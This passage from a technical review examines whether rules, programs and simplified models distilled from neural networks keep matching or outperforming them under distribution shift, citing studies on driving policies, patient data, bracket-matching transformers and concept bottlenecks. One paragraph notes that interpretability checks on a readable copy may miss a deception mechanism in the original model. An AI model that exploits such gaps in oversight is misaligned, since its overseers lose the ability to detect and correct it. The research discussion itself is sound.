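Another approach is to build the network so that it is easy to read. *A neural network model of perception and reasoning* (Blazek and Lin, 2020) describes "essence neural networks", which are trained by sorting the examples of each class into subgroups instead of gradually adjusting all the weights at once. Each neuron in the first layer separates one subgroup from another, later neurons combine these comparisons, and the final ones choose the class. If the weights are large enough, every neuron outputs 0, 1 or, for a tie, 0.5, so the network behaves like a logic circuit.

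In *Deep Distilling*, Blazek, Venkatesh and Lin (2021) condense neural networks into computer code, which can include loops and nested conditions. They report that the code solves problems orders of magnitude larger than those in the training data. When a task has a known set of rules, the method recovers them exactly.

The code is equivalent to the network, however, so on any input that both can process it has exactly the same accuracy. Any advantage over ordinary networks on those inputs must come from the special network. An experiment by Blazek and Lin supports this. They trained an essence network and an ordinary network of the same size to tell horizontal from vertical, using 56 images that each contained one full-length stripe. Then they tested both networks on new kinds of images:

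| Test images | Ordinary network's errors | Essence network's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter lines | 7.3% | 0% |
| Diagonal lines | 31.7% | 0% |
| Outlines of boxes | 32.8% | 0% |

The essence network already made no errors before anyone wrote any code. The advantage code can add is that a loop can run over an image of any size, whereas a network with 784 inputs accepts only images of 784 pixels.

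Essence networks showed no such advantage on ordinary test data. On handwritten digits, a basic essence network misclassified 2.7% of test images, compared with 1.6% for an ordinary network of the same size. A larger version that applied filters to small patches of the image did about as well as its ordinary counterpart.

### Programs that drive a car

Unlike the earlier examples, driving a racing car has no single correct answer, but engineers know what a good controller looks like. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to drive in a racing simulator and then searched for a short program that imitates it. They restricted the search to programs that switch between PID controllers, a standard engineering device. A PID controller calculates its output from the gap between a reading and its target, the sum of recent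 gaps, and how fast the reading is changing.

One of the programs they found controls acceleration with only two of the car's 29 sensors, its position on the track and its engine speed. If the car is almost exactly on the center line, the target engine speed is 0.44, and otherwise it is 0.40. The program then sets

$$\text{acceleration} = 3.97 \times \text{gap} + 0.01 \times \text{sum of last 5 gaps} + 48.79 \times \text{latest fall in engine speed}.$$

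Bewley's driving experiments showed that a copy's small deviations can lead it into situations the original seldom met. Verma and colleagues dealt with this by letting each candidate program drive, recording the situations it got into, and adding them, with the network's responses, to the data for the next round. They stopped when the program's driving score no longer improved, so the result depended on the score as well as the network. Searching for programs by score alone worked poorly, which suggests that the network helped guide the search.

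The programs were slower than the networks on the two training tracks, but they finished all four new tracks, while the networks crashed on every one. This looks like a clear win for distilled rules. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs survived only because they drove more slowly. Training had rewarded the networks with

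$$\beta\, V\cos\theta - |V\sin\theta| - V|d|,$$

where $V$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ is its angle to the track and $d$ is its distance from the center line. The first term rewards speed along the track, and the other two penalize drifting sideways and leaving the center. Rajabpour and colleagues halved $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5, which makes speed less valuable, and trained new networks. The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds, with the number of cautious networks that finished each new track:

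| Track | Program | Original network | Cautious network |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (10 of 13) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (9 of 13) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (4 of 4) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (4 of 4) |

Most of the cautious networks handled the new tracks, and those trained on Aalborg were faster than the program on all three tracks in their group. Much of the program's advantage therefore came from slower driving. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that faster programs, had the search found any, would have crashed too.

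However, only 13 of 30 cautious networks learned to complete the first training track and only 4 of 15 the second, and the table omits those that failed. A developer also has to know in advance that caution will be useful.

### Equal inputs for programs and networks

Rajabpour and colleagues found a different explanation in a second benchmark, where a simulated robot called Karel performs tasks on a grid. An earlier study had trained programs and networks on grids of at most 12 by 12 and tested them on grids of 100 by 100. On two of the five tasks, climbing stairs and escaping a maze, the programs kept a perfect score of 1.00, while a network that received the whole grid as input fell from 1.00 to 0. (The study searched for these programs by score and did not distill them from a network, so the comparison concerns only the form of the rule.)

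The programs could use only the cells next to the robot. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small, plain network the same local view plus the robot's last action. It scored 1.00 on the large grids in four of the five tasks, including two where the programs scored 0.21 and 0.45. Both the network and the programs did very badly on the fifth task. With only a local view, a network can learn a strategy such as following the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size.

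An earlier, more complex recurrent network also had a local view but scored only 0.04 on the large maze, so a local view alone wasn't enough. Even so, much of the programs' apparent robustness came from leaving out certain inputs, which a network can do too. In the clinic, the analyst could likewise retrain the network without the test order as an input instead of replacing it with a three-line rule.

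In the third benchmark, a car has to leave a parking space, and the test spaces are tighter than the training spaces. The programs' success rate fell from 26% to 16%, and the networks' from 86% to 18%. The programs' rate fell far less, but mainly because it started so low. However, 2 of the 30 programs succeeded in all 100 test cases, and none of the 15 networks did.

Rajabpour and colleagues still think that programs can generalize better on tasks that need a kind of memory that networks struggle to learn, such as a list of places left to explore. To show this, they built a maze with few walls. An automated search, in which a language model wrote candidate programs, found a standard path-finding algorithm that scored 1.00 on both small and large mazes, while the recurrent networks scored about 0.1 on both. But those networks had failed to learn even the small maze, so there was no good network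 to distill. The program also had an easier task, because its algorithm assumes that the robot can jump between distant cells.

### Tasks chosen for their short answers

In the successful cases, researchers had usually chosen a form of rule that suited the task in advance. Cranmer and colleagues used sums over pairs for physics, and Weiss and colleagues used automata for languages that automata can define. When the form didn't fit, as with nested parentheses, extraction gave an approximation that would fail outside the range of the training data. Many of these tasks were designed so that the simplest model that fits is also the one that generalizes, which is the condition in Ge and colleagues' theorem.

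The choice of networks also favors extraction. Michaud and colleagues discarded every task that their networks did not learn perfectly. That is reasonable in a test of extraction, but it makes 32 successes out of 62 weak evidence of how often a network contains a short algorithm. Even a network with a perfect test score may not contain one, as the email network shows.

*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes similar results for systems that combine networks with explicit rules. Such systems have generalized from short sums to longer ones, and from a few disks to more in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Marra and colleagues want researchers to test how much these gains depend on the built-in knowledge remaining valid in the new setting.

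The experiments in this section are good evidence that a rule of the right form can extrapolate where a network fails, but they hardly test whether distillation removes spurious correlations. The test data have longer strings, larger grids, sharper turns or denser regions of space than the training data, but the underlying law or algorithm stays the same. None of the experiments includes a spurious cue like the clinic's test order.

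## Experiments that distill rule sets from networks trained on patient data

Medical records seldom follow an exact law, so nobody can prove that a rule about patients will hold for every input. Researchers have to test the rule on patients unlike those in the training data, but most rule-extraction studies tested only on shuffled data. The main exception is Kodavanti and colleagues' study, which compared a network, distilled rules and directly learned rules on patients with extreme measurements. Two older studies help interpret its results because they show how much such comparisons depend on how well the network was trained.

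### Early rules and the networks behind them

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, worked with DNA rather than patients. They built networks out of rules from the biological literature, trained them on labelled examples and then turned them back into rules. Each unit in such a network adds up the weights of its active inputs and switches on if the total passes a threshold. Their internals-based method has four main steps:

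1. Group the inputs with similar weights and give each group its average weight.
2. Delete the groups that don't affect whether the unit switches on.
3. Retrain the thresholds on the training examples.
4. Rewrite each unit as a rule, where possible of the form "at least M of these N inputs are active".

Suppose a unit has a threshold of 11, three inputs with a weight of 6.1 and four with a weight of 1.1. One heavily weighted input plus all four lightly weighted ones gives only 10.5, while two heavily weighted inputs give 12.2. The lightly weighted inputs therefore never affect whether the unit activates, and the unit can be replaced by the rule "at least two of the three heavily weighted inputs are on".

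One task was to find splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts unneeded stretches out of the RNA copy of a gene. The extracted rules made fewer errors on new examples than the network did, though the difference was not statistically significant. The other task was to find the short DNA sequences that switch genes on. The rules had also outperformed the network on this task in an earlier test. Towell and Shavlik then changed the training procedure to reduce overfitting, which made the network more accurate. The rules' accuracy stayed about the same, so they no longer outperformed the network.

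The rules also reproduced few of the network's mistakes. On the training examples for the gene-switch task, they agreed with the network 98% of the time when it was right and 10% of the time when it was wrong. Rules need this pattern to be more accurate than the network they came from, but distillation alone didn't produce it here, because step 3 uses the true labels.

Craven and Shavlik took more care over their networks. They chose the number of hidden units by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data, and used a separate validation set to decide when to stop training. These networks outperformed the trees that TREPAN extracted from them.

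Trees extracted from networks beat directly learned trees by about seven points on the heart data, but by only 0.5 points on 20,000 stretches of DNA. The lead probably shrank because the extra cases that a network can label help most when real cases are scarce. On the DNA data, the extracted tree's main advantage was its smaller size. It had 10 branching points, while the direct trees had 66 and 155.

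Later work on hospital patients also produced copies about as accurate as their sources. Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2015), in *Distilling Knowledge from Deep Networks with Applications to Healthcare Domain*, used data on 398 children with respiratory failure. They fitted boosted trees to the networks' risk scores, which carry more information than yes-or-no answers, and the trees performed as well as the networks or better. But a boosted model adds up many trees, so it is not a short rule. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) reports a much shorter model, with ten rules taken from an ensemble of 1,000 trees that predicts how long patients stay in intensive care. The rules explained 31% of the variation in length of stay, compared with 32% for the full ensemble and 21% for a single tree learned directly from the data. However, the rules were not distilled from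 a network, and the test patients were a random sample of the same 21,023 admissions.

### How NeuroRule evolves a rule set

Kodavanti and colleagues applied their output-based method, NeuroRule, to three public data sets, on breast tumors, heart disease and diabetes. For each data set, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, then replaced the patients' true labels with the network's predictions.

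An evolutionary search then looks for rules that match those answers. It keeps a population of 100 rule sets and scores each by how often it agrees with the network. The search combines high-scoring sets, for example by joining the first rules of one to the last rules of another, and makes random changes such as moving a threshold or deleting a condition. It repeats this for 200 generations.

A rule consists of one or more conditions joined by "and", followed by a class. A condition compares an input with a fixed number or with another input, and it can multiply either one or raise it to a power. Every rule whose conditions hold adds a weighted vote for its class, and the class with the highest total wins. If no rule applies, a default rule gives the answer.

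The control is the same search run on the true labels. *EVOTER* (Shahrzad, Hodjat and Miikkulainen, 2022) introduced this search as a way to learn readable rules directly from data. One of its rule sets predicts whether an intensive-care patient's blood pressure will be low, normal or high in the next half hour. It caught 96% of the dangerous drops, with false alarms for 39% of the other cases. Emergency physicians found the rules meaningful, but three of the 17 lines in the printed set are redundant. Only the first line that applies is used, and whenever one of these three would apply, an earlier, broader line has already given the same answer.

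### Accuracy on patients with extreme values

For each share of the data used in training, the table gives the percentage of the remaining, extreme patients that each method classified correctly, averaged over ten runs:

| Data set | Training data | Network | Directly learned rules | Distilled rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | middle 80% | 75.9 | 89.2 | 90.9 |
| Breast cancer | middle 90% | 88.7 | 90.8 | 93.8 |
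| Breast cancer | middle 95% | 98.7 | 92.7 | 93.3 |
| Heart disease | middle 80% | 77.7 | 84.2 | 82.9 |
| Heart disease | middle 90% | 74.4 | 81.5 | 84.4 |
| Heart disease | middle 95% | 71.9 | 83.2 | 85.7 |
| Diabetes | middle 80% | 69.2 | 67.9 | 70.0 |
| Diabetes | middle 90% | 69.7 | 68.8 | 70.6 |
| Diabetes | middle 95% | 71.7 | 70.5 | 70.8 |
| Average | | 77.5 | 81.0 | 82.5 |

The distilled rules beat the network in seven of the nine settings, and by 4.9 points on average. On new patients from the middle of the data, the network was more accurate, averaging 86.4% against 84.4% for the distilled rules and 83.8% for the direct ones. The distilled rules therefore went from less accurate than the network to more accurate, which Hand's linear classifier never clearly did on the bank loans.

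Most of the gain is possible without the network, though. The directly learned rules were already 3.4 points better than the network on extreme patients, and distillation added about 1.5 points. That addition was fairly consistent, with the distilled rules beating the direct ones in eight of the nine settings. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the network smooths over noise in the patients' labels and so gives the search less noisy labels to fit.

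The gain over the network also varied widely, averaging 9.7 points for heart disease, 4.9 for breast cancer and 0.3 for diabetes. The diabetes data set is by far the largest of the three, so the rules helped most on the smaller data sets, where a network is more likely to overfit.

In the first row of the table, the distilled rules were 15 points more accurate than the network, so they must have contradicted it on at least 15% of those patients, even though the search had selected them for matching it. (A later section considers using such disagreement as an alarm.)

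### Short rules without the network

The distilled rule sets in the table contain about 100 conditions on average, and the direct ones about 114. With that many conditions combined with weighted votes, a doctor would struggle to check either kind.

Kodavanti and colleagues therefore ran both searches again with a second goal, using as few conditions as possible. They favored rule sets that no other rule set could beat on one goal without doing worse on the other. This cut the average length to about six conditions for the distilled rules and between six and seven for the direct ones. For breast cancer, the distilled rules had only about two.

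Limiting rule length raised the direct rules' average accuracy on extreme patients from 81.0% to 82.8%. The distilled rules barely changed, from 82.5% to 82.6%, so their advantage disappeared. The direct rules were now ahead in five of the nine settings. The network's labels and the length limit probably remove much the same noise, so a search that uses one gains little from adding the other. Dawes's equal weights had likewise beaten the models of judges without using any judge's ratings.

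Distillation didn't reliably make the rules shorter either. Kodavanti and colleagues report shorter rules in six of nine settings with the brevity goal and in five of nine without it, although they describe the distilled rules as consistently more concise.

The direct rules may have been less accurate than they could have been. Shahrzad and colleagues report 98% accuracy on breast cancer with five conditions, on a random split. In the NeuroRule experiments, the same method scored between 87.5% and 94.4% on ordinary breast-cancer patients without the brevity goal, and at most 95.7% with it. The comparison is loose because only one of the training sets includes extreme patients, but it's still a reason not to put much weight on a 1.5-point advantage.

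A short rule set, with half a dozen conditions fitted directly to real diagnoses, still did about five points better than the network on extreme patients. But the results mean that an analyst who has the diagnoses gains little accuracy by first training a network and distilling rules from it.

### Rules fitted to invented patients

Sometimes the analyst has the network but not the data. To simulate this, Kodavanti and colleagues generated as many artificial patients as the original data set contained, drawing each input at random from the range between its lowest and highest values. They recorded the network's outputs and evolved rules to match them.

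These rules were less accurate than the rules distilled from real patients, by 3.8 points on ordinary patients and 2.3 points on extreme patients. Their accuracy on extreme patients, 80.2%, was still higher than the network's but slightly lower than that of the directly learned rules.

Kodavanti and colleagues think that the network is inaccurate where it had little training data, and that the invented patients made the rules copy its behavior there. Random draws can easily produce combinations of values that no real person has. TREPAN's invented patients follow the training data more closely, so it should have this problem less often.

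If this explanation is right, the original distilled rules were robust partly because the search did not use the network's outputs for unusual patients. Matching the network over a wider range of inputs made the rules worse.

### Other reasons the network may have lost

All the results come from one network design, trained for 100 passes through the data. The training settings that Kodavanti and colleagues list don't include early stopping or a penalty on large weights, two standard protections against overfitting. In Towell and Shavlik's work, the rules' lead over the network disappeared when the network was trained better, and the same could happen here. A fair comparison would include a network trained with these protections, and probably an ensemble too.

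The form of the rules may also matter. A condition such as "blood pressure above 160" gives the same result for 170 and 240. The units in this kind of network respond in proportion to their input once they are active, so an extreme value can push the output much further than anything in training did. If this is what went wrong, a simple remedy is to replace any value outside the training range with the nearest value inside it. Kodavanti and colleagues didn't test this remedy either, so we don't know how much of the 3.4-point gain from rule form a network could match.

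The groups of extreme patients also differ in size and difficulty, which averaging over the nine settings hides. In the breast-cancer data, the network trained on the middle 95% scored 92.5% on ordinary patients and 98.7% on the extreme ones, who were evidently easier to classify, perhaps because very abnormal cells are easy to recognize. Shahrzad and colleagues count 561 cases in this data set, so the extreme 5% is only about 28 people, and each one changes the score by more than three points. For heart disease, the network did worse on the extremes as its training range widened, presumably because the patients left over were more unusual.

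NeuroRule also uses only the network's answers. In *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*, Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead start with hidden units that are active for nearly all members of a class. They find the earlier units that contribute most to these and choose a cutoff for each to turn it into a yes-or-no condition. They then describe the conditions in terms of the inputs. They criticize 1990s extraction methods for often approximating the network unfaithfully and for working badly on deeper networks.

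Kodavanti and colleagues also argue that concise rules are less likely to contain spurious correlations, but none of their tests includes a known spurious correlation. In the clinic, a search like theirs would probably choose the one-line rule about the second blood test, which does well on both of the search's goals. Testing the rule on the clinic's own extreme patients wouldn't expose the mistake.

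## Tests of whether simplified transformers behave like the originals

The rules that Kodavanti and colleagues distilled were more accurate than their networks on extreme patients, which means the rules did not always match the networks. That is an advantage when the goal is to predict disease. But someone who simplifies a language model to find out what it will do needs a simplified version that keeps matching the model when the inputs change, even where the model is wrong.

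### Three ways to simplify a bracket matcher

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether simplified transformers behave like the originals, using small models that complete strings of nested brackets, such as ([]{}). There are 20 types of bracket, and the training strings nest at most 10 deep. To choose the right closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

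A transformer searches for such earlier symbols with attention heads. At each position $i$, a head computes a query vector $q_i$, and it compares this with a key vector $k_j$ from every position up to that one. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l)}.$$

The head then passes on an average of the information at those positions, weighted by $\alpha$. The trained models had two layers with one head each. The first head seemed to work out how deeply nested each position is, and the second used that depth to find the open bracket. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second head in three ways:

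- **Main directions.** They took the queries and keys from 1,000 training strings, found the few directions that account for most of their variation, and discarded the rest of each 32-number vector.
- **Cluster centers.** They sorted the same vectors into clusters and replaced each vector with the nearest center, much as earlier researchers did when they extracted automata from recurrent networks.
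- **A single position.** They gave all the weight to the highest-scoring position. This needs no data.

They then ran the model with the simplified head in place and compared its predictions with the original's.

The original models were perfect on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training, almost perfect on new patterns, and about 75% accurate on strings nested more than 10 deep. A simplified model with four directions made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns, but diverged considerably on new patterns, which the original handled well. Simplifying by clustering produced a similar gap.

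Strings with familiar patterns are an unusually easy test, though. None is longer than 30 symbols, because long patterns almost never recur. Friedman and colleagues also tested fresh strings from the training distribution. Nearly all of these had new patterns, and the results were nearly identical to those on long strings with new patterns. The four-direction model therefore failed even on ordinary held-out data.

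On deeper strings, which are a real distribution shift, a version with eight directions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original still succeeded. A version with single-position attention matched the original closely on new patterns but not on deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate.

### Why weak directions can matter after a shift

The score $q_i \cdot k_j$ is a sum with one term for each direction. Directions with little variation contribute small terms, which decide the outcome only when the large terms are tied.

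In the trained models, one of the strongest directions shows whether a position's depth is odd or even. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this direction adds 4 to the score of a bracket whose depth has the right parity and subtracts 4 otherwise, and that a weak direction adds 1 if the depth is exactly right. In a string nested two deep, parity alone identifies the right bracket, which gets over 99% of the weight with or without the weak direction. In a string nested three deep, brackets at depths 1 and 3 have the same parity:

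| Depth of open bracket | Score | Weight in full model | Weight without the weak direction | Weight with a single position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | 5 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | −4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0 |

An analyst who looked only at shallow strings would discard the weak direction and see no harm. The last column suggests why single-position attention can beat the original. On deep strings, the original often gives the right bracket the most weight but gives too much to others, and attending only to the position with the most weight fixes this. This account fits the errors that Friedman and colleagues observed, in which the simplified models tended to attend to a position an even number of steps from the right one.

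The amount of variation along a direction is therefore a poor guide to that direction's importance. Friedman and colleagues cite evidence that how strongly a network represents a feature depends partly on how common the feature is in training and how hard it is to compute. Their first two simplifications made generalization worse because they discarded true signal.

A direction in a model's activations can also become stronger when the inputs change. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this in sparse autoencoders and transcoders in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*. Sparse autoencoders rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many, which people then try to name. Transcoders use such features to reproduce one layer's outputs from its inputs. Suppose the activations have an average squared size of 9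 along one direction and 1 along another. A summary that keeps only the first direction loses 10% of the total. If new inputs change the sizes to 4 and 6, it loses 60%. Lim and colleagues prove that the avoidable part of this loss grows roughly with the square of the distance between the directions the summary covers and those the model now uses most.

They also propose a repair that rotates the features toward the model's current directions and then refits them, using only about 2,000 unlabeled activations from the new source. They scored explanations by how much the model's output dropped when they removed the 32 features that supposedly mattered most. For a transcoder trained on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and tested on prompts designed to provoke false statements, the repair raised this score from 0.74 to 0.96. Rotation alone closed the geometric gap completely but lowered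 the score to 0.44, so covering the right directions isn't enough to make an explanation faithful.

### From Java to other languages

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test on a more practical task, predicting the next character of computer code. They trained four-layer transformers on about 200,000 Java functions, simplified one attention head at a time by keeping only its main directions, and tested the results on Java, JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified models matched the originals more often on Java than on the other languages, and the difference was statistically significant at every level of simplification.

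The simplified model matched the original less closely on other languages than on Java, and the size of this gap depended on what the model was predicting. The gap was small for spaces and for Java's reserved words, which can usually be predicted from nearby text. It was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function, which require the model to find one particular place in the text. The gap was largest for a head that seems to copy repeated text by finding an earlier occurrence and looking at what came next. When this head was reduced to 16 of its 64 directions, the model made the same predictions as the original on repeated names 75% of the time in Java and as little as 61% in another language.

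These comparisons cover only characters that the original model predicted correctly, so every disagreement is an error by the simplified model. The two models agreed less often in every language on characters that the original got wrong. Towell and Shavlik's rules likewise reproduced their network's correct answers far better than its mistakes.

Some shifts produced no gap between the simplified and original models. One was testing on Java functions with deeper nesting than any in training, perhaps because human programmers leave other clues about which bracket comes next. Another was a test in which models had to combine the verb "jump" with other words after seeing it only on its own. Earlier work found that models that pass this test represent "jump" much like other verbs, so a simplification fitted to those verbs also works for "jump".

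All of these models are small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified one head at a time. They expect that simplifying a whole chain of components at once could make the model diverge more from the original.

### Attention patterns that predict behavior

An analyst may be able to predict a model's behavior on new data without a faithful copy of the model. Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly. The counting rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones as the string is read from left to right. The 1,000 test strings, such as "())(", satisfied only the counting rule.

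All 270 models were at least 99% accurate on new strings of the familiar kind, so either rule would have seemed a faithful summary of any of them. On the test strings, 66 models accepted everything, as the counting rule does, 28 rejected at least 90%, as the nesting rule would, and many fell in between. Twelve single-layer models accepted a string there if it began with an opening parenthesis, a rule that would have given the wrong answer on half of the invalid familiar strings. The counting rule matched these twelve models on at least 99% of familiar strings but only about 45% of test strings.

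Li and colleagues then looked for signs of the nesting rule inside the models, using only familiar strings. They defined the depth at a position as the number of opening parentheses so far minus the number of closing ones, so a string breaks the nesting rule if its depth is ever negative. At the end of a string, some attention heads consistently gave every negative-depth position more attention than all the other positions, or consistently gave every one less. Models with such a head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the test strings.

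The number of layers and the training penalty on large weights also affected which rule a model followed, but they didn't account for the pattern. Among models with the same settings and mixed behavior, the median model without a depth-tracking head did no better than the bottom quarter of those with one.

To find out whether the models relied on these patterns, Li and colleagues made every head spread its attention evenly. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.5 points on average. On the test strings, models whose heads singled out negative depths followed the nesting rule less after the change. Models whose heads favored positions with depths of the same sign as the final position's depth followed the rule more. This second attention pattern predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule, even though the pattern interfered with following it.

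This last result holds when heads are sorted by their behavior on the test strings. When Li and colleagues sorted them by their behavior on familiar strings, removing either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. A quarter of the sign-matching heads also became detectors of negative depth on the test strings, so a description of a head that was correct on familiar strings could be wrong on the test strings. The effects of removing heads also carried over poorly, with a correlation of just 0.24 between familiar and test strings. Li and colleagues suspect that backup mechanisms compensate for the removed heads on familiar data but fail elsewhere.

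They conclude that an interpretation can help predict a model's behavior without identifying its cause. The evidence is a correlation across hundreds of models whose answers on the test strings are known. A developer with one large model can't check for such a correlation this way, and it would indicate the model's general tendency rather than its answer to a particular input.

### Checking for a shared mechanism

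For larger models, researchers often build a transcoder or another readable copy of a component. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a transcoder may compute its layer's outputs differently from the layer itself, and then fail on unfamiliar data. One proposed remedy is to train the transcoder to match the layer's derivatives as well, so that both respond alike to small changes in the input. Matching derivatives is a stricter test, but it still applies only near the training inputs.

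A readable copy of a model may not match the original, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the proxy fidelity problem in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. If a safety team finds no mechanism for deception in the copy, the original may still have one. The team can report only that it found none in the copy, which Barez and colleagues consider far from a useful guarantee.

One recommended check is the interchange intervention. The analyst runs the original model on two inputs, moves an internal value from one run into the other, and sees whether the output changes as the simplified model predicts. In a model that matches brackets, for example, the analyst could take the signal for "depth 3" from the run on one string and insert it into the run on another string at depth 5. If the model uses depth to find brackets, it should now close the bracket at depth 3. *Natural Language Autoencoders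 Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the related point that an explanation drawn from a replacement model primarily describes the replacement. Interventions provide evidence about the original when researchers measure their effect on the original's output.

Agreement on answers is weaker evidence. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared 11 language models on yes-or-no questions about short passages. They deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much each model's preference for "yes" changed. For a typical pair, one model's preferences explained 72% of the variation in the other's, but the effects of the deletions explained only 45%. The first figure is high partly because both models often answered correctly. Among questions that both answered correctly, the deletion effects explained more of the variation than the preferences did. Attention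 patterns were very similar across the models that could be inspected, yet they explained less than 1% of the variation in deletion effects for a typical pair. These were independent models rather than simplified copies, so the figures may not be typical of transcoders.

A simplified version of a network can stop matching it when the input changes slightly. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) searched small image classifiers for circuits, which are small sets of components that reproduce a network's output on their own. The usual search checks circuits on sample images. Depending on the dataset, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits it found stayed close to the network under every slight alteration of those images. When they built a formal proof into the search, all the circuits stayed close, and they were only slightly larger. But on one dataset this search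 took about 50 minutes per circuit instead of a quarter of a second, and the proof covers small alterations of particular images, not new kinds of image.

For larger shifts, researchers still have to test on other data. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) finds a circuit on one version of a task and measures its faithfulness on another. It counts a failure only if the shortfall is larger than resampling the test cases could produce, which is 5.6 points in the median case. Smaller gaps between familiar and shifted data may be due to chance.

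### What agreement on familiar data supports

Bewley's point that a faithfulness score applies only to the data it was measured on also holds for transformers. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) includes this limit in its definition of the score, which requires a stated distribution of inputs.

Suppose the summary matches the model's answers on all of 1,000 fresh cases drawn at random from the training source. Then, with 95% confidence, the two disagree on less than about 0.3% of cases from that source, and their accuracies there differ by at most the same amount. An analyst can therefore use the summary in place of the model for cases from that source. The result doesn't show that the model *uses* the summary's rule, because the counting and nesting rules would both have passed this kind of test. It also can't rule out a second rule that determines the model's answers on other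 inputs, as the first-symbol rule did in Li and colleagues' twelve models.

Looking inside the model can narrow the possible explanations, but seldom to one. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on an algebraic task. One team published a detailed account of the algorithm the networks had learned, a second argued that this account was incomplete and offered another, and a third found both incomplete.

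Measuring faithfulness requires the model's outputs but not the true answers, so an analyst can repeat the measurement as soon as inputs from a new source arrive. The clinic could have run its network and the three-line rule on the 100 nursing-home residents before any of them had a diagnosis. The two would have disagreed on 30 residents. That would have been enough to show that the rule no longer described the network, but not to show which of the two to trust.

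## Tests of concept bottleneck models under distribution shift

An analyst who simplifies a finished network has to keep checking that the simplified version still matches it. A concept bottleneck model avoids much of that checking because its readable step is part of the model. It first predicts human-named concepts, such as "has a black wing", and then predicts the label from the concept scores alone. After a distribution shift, though, the scores may stop matching what is in the image, or the concepts may stop predicting the label.

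### Two stages and three ways to train them

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) write the model as $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$. The concept detectors $g$ turn an image $x$ into one score per concept, and the label predictor $f$ turns those scores into a prediction $\hat{y}$. One of their models graded arthritis in knee X-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. Another identified 200 bird species in photographs using 112 concepts, such as wing color and beak shape. Training requires the correct concepts and label for every image.

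They compared three ways of training the two parts:

- An independent bottleneck trains the detectors on images and the label predictor on the true concepts, and connects the two only afterwards.
- A sequential bottleneck trains the detectors first and then trains the label predictor on their output, so it can adjust to the detectors' usual mistakes.
- A joint bottleneck trains both parts at once to minimize the label error plus $\lambda$ times the concept error. If $\lambda$ is small, the scores can drift away from the named concepts when this helps to predict the label.

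A person can also correct the model while it is in use. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, they can overwrite that score, and the label predictor then computes a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by filling in the true values from the dataset. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the root-mean-square error from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a grading scale of 0 to 3. With all ten concepts corrected, the independent bottleneck did best, presumably because its label predictor had learned from true concepts. Corrections slightly increased the error of a joint model trained with little weight on the concepts.

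None of these models is a distilled rule, since they learn from true concepts and labels without a source model. Post-hoc versions come closer because they freeze a trained network, add detectors that read concepts from its activations, and train a new label predictor on the detectors' scores. But the new predictor usually learns from the true labels, so it needn't reproduce the network's mistakes. *AnyBottle* (2026) instead trains the bottleneck to match the network's behavior, which makes the bottleneck a distilled rule. *AnyBottle* warns that the network may still have problems even if the bottleneck is compact and its concepts are sensible.

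### Birds on new backgrounds

To test a broken spurious correlation, Koh and colleagues built a dataset called TravelingBirds. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background, with a different kind of place for each species. In training, for example, every robin might appear against the sky. They then shuffled the pairings for the test, so that robins might all appear on grassy plains. The table gives the percentage of birds that each model misidentified, alongside the results for models that they trained and tested on the original photographs:

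| Model | Original photographs | Shuffled backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5 | 62.7 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9 | 48.2 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3 | 49.6 |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0 | 48.2 |

The concept bottleneck models were less accurate than the standard network on ordinary photographs but 13 to 15 points more accurate after the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues attribute this advantage to species sharing concepts. All robins have the same background in training, but black wings occur in many species and therefore on many backgrounds, so the background is a weaker predictor of black wings than of species.

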